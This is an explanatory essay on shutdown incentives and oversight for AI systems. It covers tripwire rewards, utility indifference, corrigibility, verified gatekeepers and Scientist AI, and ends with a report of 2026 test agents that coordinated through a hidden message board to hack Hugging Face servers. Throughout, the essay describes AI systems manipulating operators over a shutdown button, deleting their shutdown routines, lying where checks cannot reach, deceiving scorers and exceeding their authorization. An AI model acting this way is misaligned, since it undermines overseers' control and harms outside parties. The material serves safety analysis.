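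Take γ = 0.9, p = 0.95, q = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Then f(0.95) is about 0.053 and f(0.5) is 1. R' must be more than 0.053/0.01, or about 5.3, and less than 0.9/0.1 = 9. A payment of 7 works:

| Probability of W' | Value of shutting down | Value of carrying on | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 | At most 0.95 × 0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.485 | Shuts down |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | At least 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | Carries on |

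These figures, like Armstrong's derivation, leave out the ordinary rewards in W', but his full formula includes them in both worlds. An AI with that formula could earn at least 9 by carrying on in either world, so it would never shut down for 7. With the extra rewards included, R' must be between about 15.3 and 18. The condition in the theorem stays the same, but a designer who took the shutdown reward from the derivation and the ordinary rewards from the formula would build an AI that ignores leaks.

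An AI that knows the rules and calculates every cell would rarely be in doubt, because flips are impossible in W and a single one would rule W out. Doubt arises when the AI takes shortcuts, because a surprise could then be an error in the shortcut. Suppose the AI starts by giving W' a probability of 0.001, then sees an anomaly that it would expect 1 time in 10 in W' but only 1 time in 10,000 in W. The probability of W' rises to about one half, and the AI in the table carries on. A second, independent anomaly of the same kind raises it to 99.9%, and the AI shuts down. On a machine with frequent faults, the AI would usually shut down before it finished a bridge.

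A more patient AI is harder to stop. With q = 0.5, an AI with γ = 0.9 needs a threshold p above 0.91, while one with γ = 0.999, which plans about a thousand turns ahead, needs p above 0.999. The designers could reduce the second threshold to about 0.91 by lowering q to 0.01, but the AI might then stop whenever it is more than 1% suspicious. Alternatively, they could accept an AI that stops once the probability has stayed above p for n turns. Armstrong shows that the condition then relaxes to f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ^n. For γ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ten turns, p can be as low as about 0.61, but the AI may run for ten turns after it first becomes suspicious.

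### Faking evidence and looking for it

The AI might try to convince itself that it is in W' to get the reward of 7. This would gain it nothing, because R' depends on whether the world is W', not on what the AI believes. Suppose W' has a probability of 0.01, and the AI considers planting a false record of flipped bits, forgetting that it did so, and shutting down next turn. It evaluates this plan with its current beliefs. The plan is worth at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 7, or about 1.05, while carrying on honestly is worth at least 8.91. Armstrong has to assume that the AI's probabilities remain consistent when it reasons about itself.

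Genuine evidence never has negative value to an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note in a proof. Suppose W' has a probability of one half and the AI would earn the maximum in W. If it carries on without ever learning the truth, it expects to earn 5. If a free test would reveal the truth by the next turn, it expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.15, so it would give up as much as 3.15 for the test. The AI could look harmlessly by recalculating some cells, but it could also lay virtual gravel in a startling pattern to see whether anything odd happens next. If operators are watching, it has an instrumental reason to provoke them, even though it would shut down on discovering that it had succeeded.

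The reward must also depend on a fact that the AI can't bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Their example of a riggable event involves a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the guests are under 18, people check 1% of the robot's decisions, and it loses a point for every mistake they catch. If it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 points per guest. It therefore gives them to everyone, which earns it 0.99.

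The AI can't rig whether the virtual world is open to outside influence, because its choices don't decide that, but it might be able to rig whether an outside influence has occurred. An AI that understood row hammer, for example, could cause a bit flip. If the designers gave the AI R' for shutting down after any flip, it would have a reason to look for hardware faults and trigger them.

The AI's reward in W' must also depend on what it does. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this in general for unriggable events. So if the AI received the same reward in W' whether or not it shut down, it would behave as though W' were impossible and keep working no matter how many cells were flipped.

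Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose a broader tripwire, in which shutdown is an AI's only final goal. For instance, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer access in exchange for useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down. Once shut down, it couldn't keep checking that it had met its goal, whereas an AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips might count them forever to be sure. Training might still produce the wrong goal. An AI that learned to value pressing the button could disconnect it first, so that it could keep pressing. A shutdown-seeking AI might also manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this worry less serious than it sounds. Armstrong's AI doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it has its own button.

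### Knowing about reality but discounting the knowledge

Armstrong had originally hoped for an AI that could keep working after it learned of real-world influence, by leaving that knowledge out of its calculations. The AI would look for the action with the highest expected u that a certain machine, A, could compute. It would also know that it is machine A, and so that machine A can calculate anything it calculates. If it modified itself, for example by adding a processor, it could no longer assume this, so it would avoid modifying itself because its new results might be beyond what machine A can compute.

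The inference also fails if a technician adds the processor, so "I will not attempt to modify myself" turns into "I will attempt to prevent myself from being modified", which is a preference about the real world. A ban on self-modification would restrict only the AI's own actions, but an agent that maximizes expected utility ranks outcomes, and a modified machine is the same outcome whoever modified it. Armstrong saw that the AI might devote an isolated part of itself to manipulating reality, and he dropped the idea. Under u*, by contrast, the technician's interference only gives the AI evidence for H2 and a reason to switch off.

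His *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* describes a simpler design, in which people physically confine the AI until a time T, reward it only for what happens before T, switch it off at T, and read its output only afterwards. Unlike in the original design, they can't safely watch it work, because what they see might lead them to intervene before T, and the AI would then have a reason to influence them.

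Armstrong concedes that the simpler design works if its assumptions are perfect but isn't robust if they are slightly wrong. If the AI has even a small probability of valuing something after T, it might add manipulation to its output whenever doing so doesn't reduce its reward. To counter this, people could limit the length of the output, or define the reward so that any computing used for manipulation reduces it.

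### Indifference to an off switch

If an AI has a goal in our world, evidence of the outside world is no reason for it to stop. People have to control its shutdown button instead, and its utility function has to keep it from interfering with them.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, show why a fixed payment for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose an AI scores 1 if nobody presses the button, and c if somebody presses it and the AI shuts down. The chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 0.1 of its score for running, the AI can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its options are worth

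leave the button alone: 0.5 + 0.5c,
discourage a press: 0.81 + 0.1c,
provoke a press: 0.09 + 0.9c.

If c is below 0.775, the AI discourages people from pressing. If c is above 1.025, the AI provokes them to press, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do something harmful to get itself shut down. In this simple case, setting c to 1, the most the AI could otherwise score, avoids both problems. But if a flood damages the bridge and the most the AI could otherwise score falls to 0.7, setting c to 1 is too high.

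*Utility indifference* proposes to adjust the payment automatically. In the scenario with a person at a detonator, let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Let E1 be the worlds in a group where X comes out as 1, E0 those where it comes out as 0, and U the average utility of a set of worlds. The AI keeps its old utility u in every other world, but in the worlds of E1 its utility becomes

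v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

On average, the AI now values being blown up as much as surviving. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 and destruction is worth 0. The explosives work 99% of the time unless the AI first takes control of them, but taking control raises the risk that the takeover fails for some other reason from 1% to 2%. With the old utility, leaving the explosives alone is worth about 0.01 and taking control is worth 0.98. With the new one, being blown up mid-takeover is worth 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so leaving them alone is worth 0.99 and taking control is still worth 0.98. The AI therefore leaves the explosives alone, and they almost certainly destroy it.

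Armstrong recommends a physically random X because if the AI worked out that the explosion was certain, it would have no worlds in E0 to average over, and the correction would divide zero by zero. The method also covers only this one switch. A critic pointed out that the AI behaves as if the explosives will never go off, so it would still hide its plans from people who might have other ways of stopping it. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least deal with those other ways first, which would give people time.

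### The lottery ticket

Another critic argued that an agent made indifferent to dying would buy a lottery ticket and kill itself if it lost. Suppose the ticket has a 1% chance of a net gain of 99 and otherwise loses 1, so its average value is zero. If the agent commits to dying when it loses, it has a utility of 99 in every world where it survives. Since it values death as much as survival, it seems to get 99 in the other worlds too, which makes the plan worth 99. After losing, the agent would no longer have a reason to kill itself, so it would have to remove its own indifference in advance or arrange for someone else to kill it. The critic concluded that indifference is unstable.

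Armstrong replied that an agent that dies after losing is assigned the utility of having lost and survived. The critic then described an agent that sets the plan in motion and closes its eyes, so that it can't tell whether it has won or lost before the killer comes. If the designers group worlds by what the agent has observed, winners and losers fall in the same group. Nearly all the survivors in that group are winners, so the agents that die are assigned an average utility that comes mostly from winners.

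An early version of the proposal did group worlds by the agent's observations, but the 2010 formula groups them by their actual history up to X, which includes the result of the draw. A loser who dies therefore gets the same value as a loser who survives, −1, and the plan is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, the same as not playing. Armstrong added that the agent is indifferent only to how X turns out, not to death in general, so its utility doesn't change in worlds where X never happens. The critic accepted this answer.

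The objection therefore doesn't defeat the 2010 formula, but it shows what can go wrong when an agent is indifferent to only part of reality. The agent still cares about the rest, including the lottery. If it values the ignored outcome by an average over other outcomes, it can gain by choosing which cases go into the average. An AI that maximizes u* can't do this, because u* assigns a fixed value of 2 if H2 is true. The designers must choose that value well, though, as the narrow range for R' shows.

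The lottery trick does work against a later proposal that followed Armstrong's. In that design, the agent values an action a as

0.75 × E[normal utility | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[shutdown utility | a, press],

whatever the real chance of a press. If it buys a ticket and commits to pressing the button when it loses, the "no press" cases contain only winners. The agent then acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Similarly, if an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if it hits, and then act as if the chance were 25%. It could also frighten its operators after every setback, so that they press the button in exactly the cases it wants to exclude.

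The 2010 method has a different flaw, which Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found by considering an AI that makes a series of decisions. Suppose Armstrong's correction switches an AI from its normal goal to a shutdown goal when a shutdown button is pressed. The AI can get 10 utility from its normal goal and 4 from shutting down properly, so the correction adds 6 after a press. If the AI deletes its shutdown routine, the most it can get after a press might fall to 1. If its utility function allows the correction to be recalculated later, the correction rises to 9 and the total is still 10. An AI that can rewrite itself then has no reason to keep the routine, because deleting it doesn't lower the total. If the function doesn't allow recalculation, the AI will disapprove of its future selves using a different correction.

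*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under favourable conditions, indifference still yields a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the human stays vigilant and keeps the ability to shut down the AI and any agents it has created, and that the AI can take precautions without setting back its own goals. It also assumes that the AI can still obey at the second step, whatever it did at the first.

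*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley argues that such agents would be useful and would let people shut them down. The lottery ticket is a natural test for this proposal too, since an agent that ignores those probabilities might gain by arranging for an early shutdown whenever it loses.

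## What an indifferent system can tell about real consequences

A shutdown button helps when the real world disturbs the simulation, but not when the simulation runs perfectly, the AI stops on time, and the firm then builds a bridge that rusts through after twenty years. Before ordering the steel, the engineers could ask the AI what will happen to the real bridge. The answer will be useful only if the AI knows enough to predict this and something leads it to tell them.

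### Three AIs that miss the rust

Suppose the programmers left rust out of the simulation, and three different AIs find the same design, which scores 1.

The *informed* AI has read the firm's engineering library. It predicts that the real bridge will rust through, but it still ranks the design first because rust doesn't affect the score. The *uninformed* AI has dealt only with the simulated river and has no beliefs about the real one, which is what cousin_it hoped to achieve with a prior that gives the outside world zero probability. The *misinformed* AI has a model of the real river, but the surveyors sampled the water above the reach of the tide, so it assumes the river is fresh and predicts a century without serious corrosion.

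| AI | Its prediction for the real bridge | An honest answer | What the firm would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Collapse in the twentieth winter | "Twenty years" | A reason to answer truthfully |
| Uninformed | None | "I can't tell" | Data about the real river |
| Misinformed | Stands for a century | "A hundred years" | Better data about the real river |

The informed AI is best placed to help, but its objective by itself gives it no reason to tell the truth or to lie. Its answer then depends on something else, such as habits left over from training. If the engineers give more computing time to AIs that report good results, and its objective counts later runs, it has a reason to tell them the bridge will last a hundred years. The uninformed AI might take the question to be about the virtual bridge and give the same answer. That answer is true in the simulation, but the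 engineers could easily think it refers to a real bridge.

All three AIs may therefore give the engineers the same answer. The engineers could test them on old bridges whose fate they already know. The misinformed AI would give wrong answers about bridges over tidal rivers, and the uninformed AI could only guess. A good record on old bridges is encouraging, but an AI with a reason to mislead the engineers could answer truthfully wherever they can check and lie about the new bridge. Researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the general problem of getting a system to report what it internally predicts when nobody can verify the report.

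### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which a decision improves, on average, if the agent can learn something before making it. In symbols, for an enquiry with result i,

VOI = E[max EU(a | i)] − max EU(a),

where each maximum is over the available actions a. The first term is the expected utility of choosing with the result in hand, and the second is the expected utility of the best choice without it.

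Suppose the AI has two designs. Design A scores 10 in the model, but has a 0.3 chance of being worth −100 in reality because of something the model leaves out. Otherwise it is worth 10 in reality too. Design B is worth 9 in both. An agent that cares about reality compares

A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23,
B: 9,

and chooses B. If it could first run a perfect check on A, it would build A in the 70% of cases where A is sound and B in the rest. That is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the check is worth 0.7.

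The indifferent AI counts only the score in the model. It chooses A, which scores 10, even if the check shows that A will collapse, so the check is worth nothing to it. If the check takes even one computing step that the AI could have used to design better bridges, the AI has a slight reason not to run it. This holds even if the corrosion tables are already in its memory and the calculation would take a second.

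The same thing happens with any virtual objective. If a fact about reality gives the AI no information about the virtual history v, then EU(a | i) equals EU(a) for every action, and the two terms in the formula cancel. Facts about the real river can still be valuable to the AI if they help it predict the simulated one, for example if an engineering textbook saves it a thousand trial runs. But the engineers need to hear about differences between the two rivers, and these don't help the AI predict the simulated one.

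The firm gets most of the benefit from knowing that A has a 0.3 chance of a fault, even without a perfect check. If it builds whatever the AI ranks first, it gets A, worth −23 on average. If it knows about the 0.3 chance, it builds B and gets 9, a gain of 32. A perfect check adds only another 0.7, and a slightly imperfect one may add nothing. If a check never raises a false alarm but misses one fault in ten, the chance of a fault after A passes is still 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. A is then worth about 5.5, so the firm should still build B. With these numbers, such a check has to catch about 98% of faults before it can change the decision.

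A search tends to produce designs that have a perfect score and still carry a 0.3 chance of disaster. Suppose that of every 10,000 designs the AI tries, seven score 10 because they are excellent bridges and three score 10 because they exploit a gap in the model. Designs that exploit a gap are rare, but they make up 30% of those with a perfect score. A commenter under Mennen's post found it hard to imagine a virtual world close enough to ours for its solutions to transfer. Mennen replied that this would probably limit what people could do with such an AI, but that plenty of engineering needs no more explicit physics than we already have. The commenter answered that human designers also respect many constraints that they can't easily put into words, and that by default these won't carry over into a virtual world.

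The firm could reward the AI for accurate forecasts about real bridges. The AI would then have a reason to do the check, but its objective would no longer be virtual. The firm would also face the problems of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles, such as forecasts that affect what they predict.

### A cure that also kills

Armstrong gives an example in which a design passes its tests but later kills people. An AI receives detailed models of biology and epidemics, along with the goal of curing the flu. People test the treatment it proposes, find that it makes patients almost immune, and use it everywhere. Some years later the treatment kills everyone who received it, which still meets the AI's goal because dead people can't catch the flu.

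The AI in this story doesn't need to care about real people. Suppose its score depends on the number of flu cases over fifty virtual years in a town that would otherwise have 100 a year. A treatment that prevents 95% of them leaves 5 a year, or 250 in all. One that works equally well but kills the whole town after three years leaves 15, so the AI prefers it. A two-year trial on real patients couldn't reveal the difference, because both treatments would leave 5 cases a year.

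Armstrong concludes that people must understand how a solution works and also make sure that it works only in that way. One of his remedies is to define death in the model and then check whether the AI reaches its goal through people's deaths. In the town above, this would expose the lethal treatment at once. But the check covers only harms that somebody thought to define, so a treatment that left everyone blind would pass. It also misses deaths caused by a process the biologists left out of the model, because the virtual patients would survive.

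His other remedy is to make the virtual world very different from ours. The more different it is, the surer people can be that a solution has no hidden second effect. An AI that only ranks compounds by how well they fit a site on a protein can't favour those that kill people later, because nothing in its model corresponds to dying. One of the compounds may still be poisonous, but only by chance, and ordinary drug trials test for such accidents. The drawback is that people receive a list of compounds to investigate, whereas the richer model would have given them a treatment.

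Armstrong also advises against putting human-like minds in the virtual world, because the AI might try to manipulate them. But a firm that wants to study an epidemic needs some model of how people behave.

### Agents inside designs

More testing in the model may not resolve Mennen's worry about designs that contain an agent. Suppose the bridge's control system reads 20 sensors, each either on or off. A policy has to give a command for each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of readings. If only 200,000 of them occur on the simulated river, the commands for the other 848,576 have no effect on the score. So two control systems could behave identically throughout the simulation and still behave differently on the real river.

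In an unfamiliar situation, an ordinary controller would probably do something useless, but one that contains an agent could do something effective, such as deceiving the inspectors who want to close a real bridge. The AI that designed this controller is indifferent to our world, but the controller isn't, because its goal concerns whichever bridge it is attached to.

Each of Mennen's remedies has a difficulty. Banning agents from designs requires a line between agents and controllers, and by the minimal definition even a thermostat is an agent. Inspecting the designs for agents requires a reliable detector, which Mennen didn't have. Another remedy is to allow only agents that care about nothing but the toy world. A commenter replied that this proposal would be much more valuable with a recipe, or at least a proof that one exists, since otherwise one could just as well propose designing the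 AI "in such a way" that it is already friendly. Mennen agreed that he had no recipe. He conceded that building in this restriction might be about as hard as building a general-purpose AI with the right goals, though his intuition was that it would be easier.

Even if the restriction worked, the firm would have a problem. A controller that cares only about the toy river has no reason to look after a real bridge, so the component the firm had made safe might still let the deck fall.

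### A separate check against a model of our world

A virtual objective gives the AI no reason to check its designs against reality, so someone else has to check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods in which a verifier must approve an AI's output before it can affect the world. These methods have three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the output would affect the outside world. The term is broader here than in the robot experiments, where it meant a trained network. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* determines whether the policy meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

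For the cable controller, the world model would cover wind, steel, traffic and motors. The specification might require that the chance of the deck failing with people on it stay below one in a million over ten years. The verifier would have to prove that bound or reject the policy. The proof certificate is about the policy, so it holds even if the AI that proposed the policy is indifferent, hostile or impossible to understand. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of code can check one.

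Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone gives enough assurance. They point out that about a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with standard test suites and automated attacks in the lower half. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the possible behaviour it hasn't covered yet.

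They suggest automating this work by training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. It would know little about the outside world, like the uninformed bridge AI. Here its ignorance does no harm, because a valid proof remains valid outside the model. But the certificate is only as good as the specification and world model it refers to. In the flu case, a specification that forbids extra deaths would rule out the treatment that kills virtual patients, but not one that kills through a process missing from the world model.

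Dalrymple, also known as davidad, had developed his own plan along these lines. A commenter described it as a set of boxes in which shielded hardware holds the AI, an interface lets it submit policies only to the formal world model, and a mathematical check then examines each policy. The AI can have any goals. The commenter thought the technical challenges daunting but was more sceptical about governance and coordination, because a developer in a hurry can leave out the boxes.

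### Whether any checkable model is good enough

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for a model that anyone could verify. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

Dalrymple and colleagues first propose to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets a specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The rule is sound, but it requires a very accurate model over long periods. Suppose each step is an hour and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then 99.98% over a week but only about 42% over a century. To get 99.9% over a century, the firm would need an ε of about one in a billion. A short guarantee that the firm renews each week is far easier to obtain, and they suggest limiting how long a system may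 run before someone verifies it again.

Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This shows at most that some accurate model is possible, and the AI's own model might be a neural network that no person or proof checker can interpret.

They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is useful to a regulator who wants to dispute a particular assumption, but it doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to hold.

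In an online discussion of the paper, a critic doubted that people could build an understandable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The critic added that caution wouldn't help much, because if the model can't distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, a cautious verifier has to reject all code. A defender replied that the model needs to predict only what matters to the specification, just as engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the climate. The critic answered that the variables that matter for safety may depend on almost anything else, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the world.

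Both have a point, because the difficulty depends on the specification. "The deck will not fail in winds below a given speed" is a claim about steel and air. Whether "nobody will come to harm because of this bridge" is true also depends on the people who cross it, the town that grows on the far bank, and what people decide to carry across. The flu case is like the second specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the policy to be safe for every one of them. The controller would then have to keep the bridge standing whether or not lorry drivers obey the wind closures. This avoids having to predict what the drivers will do, but if the set includes a driver who rams a tower with a fuel tanker, perhaps no policy would meet the requirement.

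They would also monitor the system in use. If observations stop matching the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Armstrong's AI, by contrast, stops when our world disturbs the simulation. The monitor might detect unexpected corrosion in the bridge's second year, long before the twentieth winter. It wouldn't save the flu patients if the first sign of trouble came after everyone had been treated.

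### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme based on this approach since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". This is no longer its focus.

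In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills his programme had planned to develop in specialized AIs would soon arrive anyway, so ARIA stopped selecting a team for that work. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for uses in physical systems. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

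In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, roughly as the commenter on davidad's plan had feared. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA took applications until 1 July 2026 from teams that would verify security-critical components or test them by attacking them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

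In late 2026 the programme is active, but it isn't building the full gatekeeper for AI actions in the world. Ammann still wants some parts of that design, namely specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and monitors that check whether observations fit the model.

The objection about world models is also easier to answer in cybersecurity, because a program's code is an exact description of what the program should do. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But the code doesn't perfectly match the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, the same kind of gap that row hammer opens in a simulation.

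### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The gatekeeper needs something that can predict real consequences. An AI with goals of its own might distort its predictions to serve those goals, and an AI that cares only about a virtual river has no reason to predict real consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third possibility, *Scientist AI*, which would be trained to understand our world without wanting anything in it.

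The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The estimates are meant to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on all the data. An engineer could ask for the probability that bridge design A will collapse within a century. The Scientist AI could answer 0.3 without caring about the bridge, and the engineer could then use that answer to work out that a perfect check is worth 0.7.

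Bengio and colleagues suggest that their Scientist AI could predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect, so that its answers don't become a means of influence. This resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

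Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They hope to train an AI that is very unlikely to develop goals, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain one that already had them.

The developers label the training data so that "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" is a fact about the engineer. The predictor has to assign a separate probability to the bridge being safe. This should keep it from learning to repeat what people say or to imitate their goals.

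The other feature is *consequence-invariant* training, in which the developers can score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never on what happens after people use its answers. They also cannot choose between two versions by seeing which did better in use. They can record the observed results of a prediction only as data for a later training run.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose savers read its forecast of a bank run, and the chance of a run is 0.9 if the forecast is above one half and 0.1 otherwise. Either 0.9 or 0.1 would be correct if published, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other, but the choice changes how likely a run is. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a separate program around the predictor. A preference about the real world enters the system there, through explicit rules that the program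 has to follow and people can audit.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

They define R by grouping all possible predictors according to how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because causing a great harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm. The theorem doesn't prove either claim, and if C were a billion, the limit would be one, which rules nothing out. They specify requirements for the system but report no experiments on a working one.

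The bridge AI and a Scientist AI differ in what their training rewards. The bridge AI gains nothing by knowing that the real river is salty. A Scientist AI that took a salty river for fresh would explain the corrosion of nearby piers badly, and training would correct it. But a Scientist AI can learn only from the data it has. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to missing data or computing power from their safety claim, and they treat as a separate question whether the data are enough to recognize a given hazard. If nothing in the data indicates that the flu treatment kills years later, a perfectly honest predictor will report a low risk. It also won't look for the missing evidence, so people have to decide which experiments are worth running.

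They don't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge either. Their predictor must give its reasons as statements in ordinary language and assign a probability to each, which makes it harder to hide a false conclusion behind a plausible argument. A belief the predictor can't put into words could still escape this check.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. The benefit depends on how independent the parts are. If a predictor and a verifier each independently miss one fault in a thousand, both will miss only one fault in a million. But if the firm built both from the same survey, which sampled the river only above the tide, both will miss the rust.

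## What trained systems have done when tests touched real systems

The bridge AI is imaginary, so we could stipulate what it values. The nearest real cases come from 2026, when trained models working on security tests broke into computers belonging to outside organizations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed the first case in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

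We can't read a trained model's objective from a formula. A model that attacks a real company during a test might be trying to get a high score, wrongly believe that the company is part of the test, or be repeating a habit that training rewarded. The main evidence for why it acted is its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This shows the model's written conclusions, which may differ from what caused the action.

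### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer. An agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that any other method would fail. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task, which the test's developers hadn't intended.

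Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other. Over five days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that the attacking agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test, rather than to steal answers. They didn't need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper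 that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check the transcript of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Suppose a pass is worth 1 and an agent believes there is a 0.9 probability of a second check that the calculated flag would fail. Submitting that flag is then worth 0.1, and a trick certain to get past the check would add 0.9. If the agent had known there was no check, the flag would have been worth 1 and the trick would have added nothing. So a false belief about the scoring could have supplied nearly all the incentive to look for information on somebody else's servers.

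METR used an AI model to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
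| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. These figures are rough. METR didn't have time to check the sorting closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the sorting, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

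The agents did not think Hugging Face was simulated. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. METR searched transcripts for any agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, and found none. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another acknowledged that it was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. METR found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

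The agents expected a check that would enforce the rules and set out to deceive it, so a mistaken belief about the scoring doesn't fully explain this either. An agent that wanted to do the task as instructed would have reported that it was impossible.

A goal about the score explains much more. One agent prepared an experiment on the scorer that would have benefited other agents after its own run ended. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of over 20% of failing its own task, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. An agent trying to pass its own task would make this kind of expected-utility comparison.

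Other agents gave up their own chance of passing. One still had a very large computing budget left when its peers asked it to end its run early and report what the scorer did. It agreed, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero because it had seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it for that. By its own estimate, it therefore had little to lose, but a goal confined to its own score would still give it no reason to help the others.

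Training may explain why the agents cooperated. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Similar behaviour had appeared during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent that needed online files to complete a spreadsheet tried to get around the block on its internet access. Four days later, another agent was missing a scientific data file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI notes that the main model had trained while such a message board was available. If runs that used the board earned higher rewards, training would have strengthened the habit of using it.

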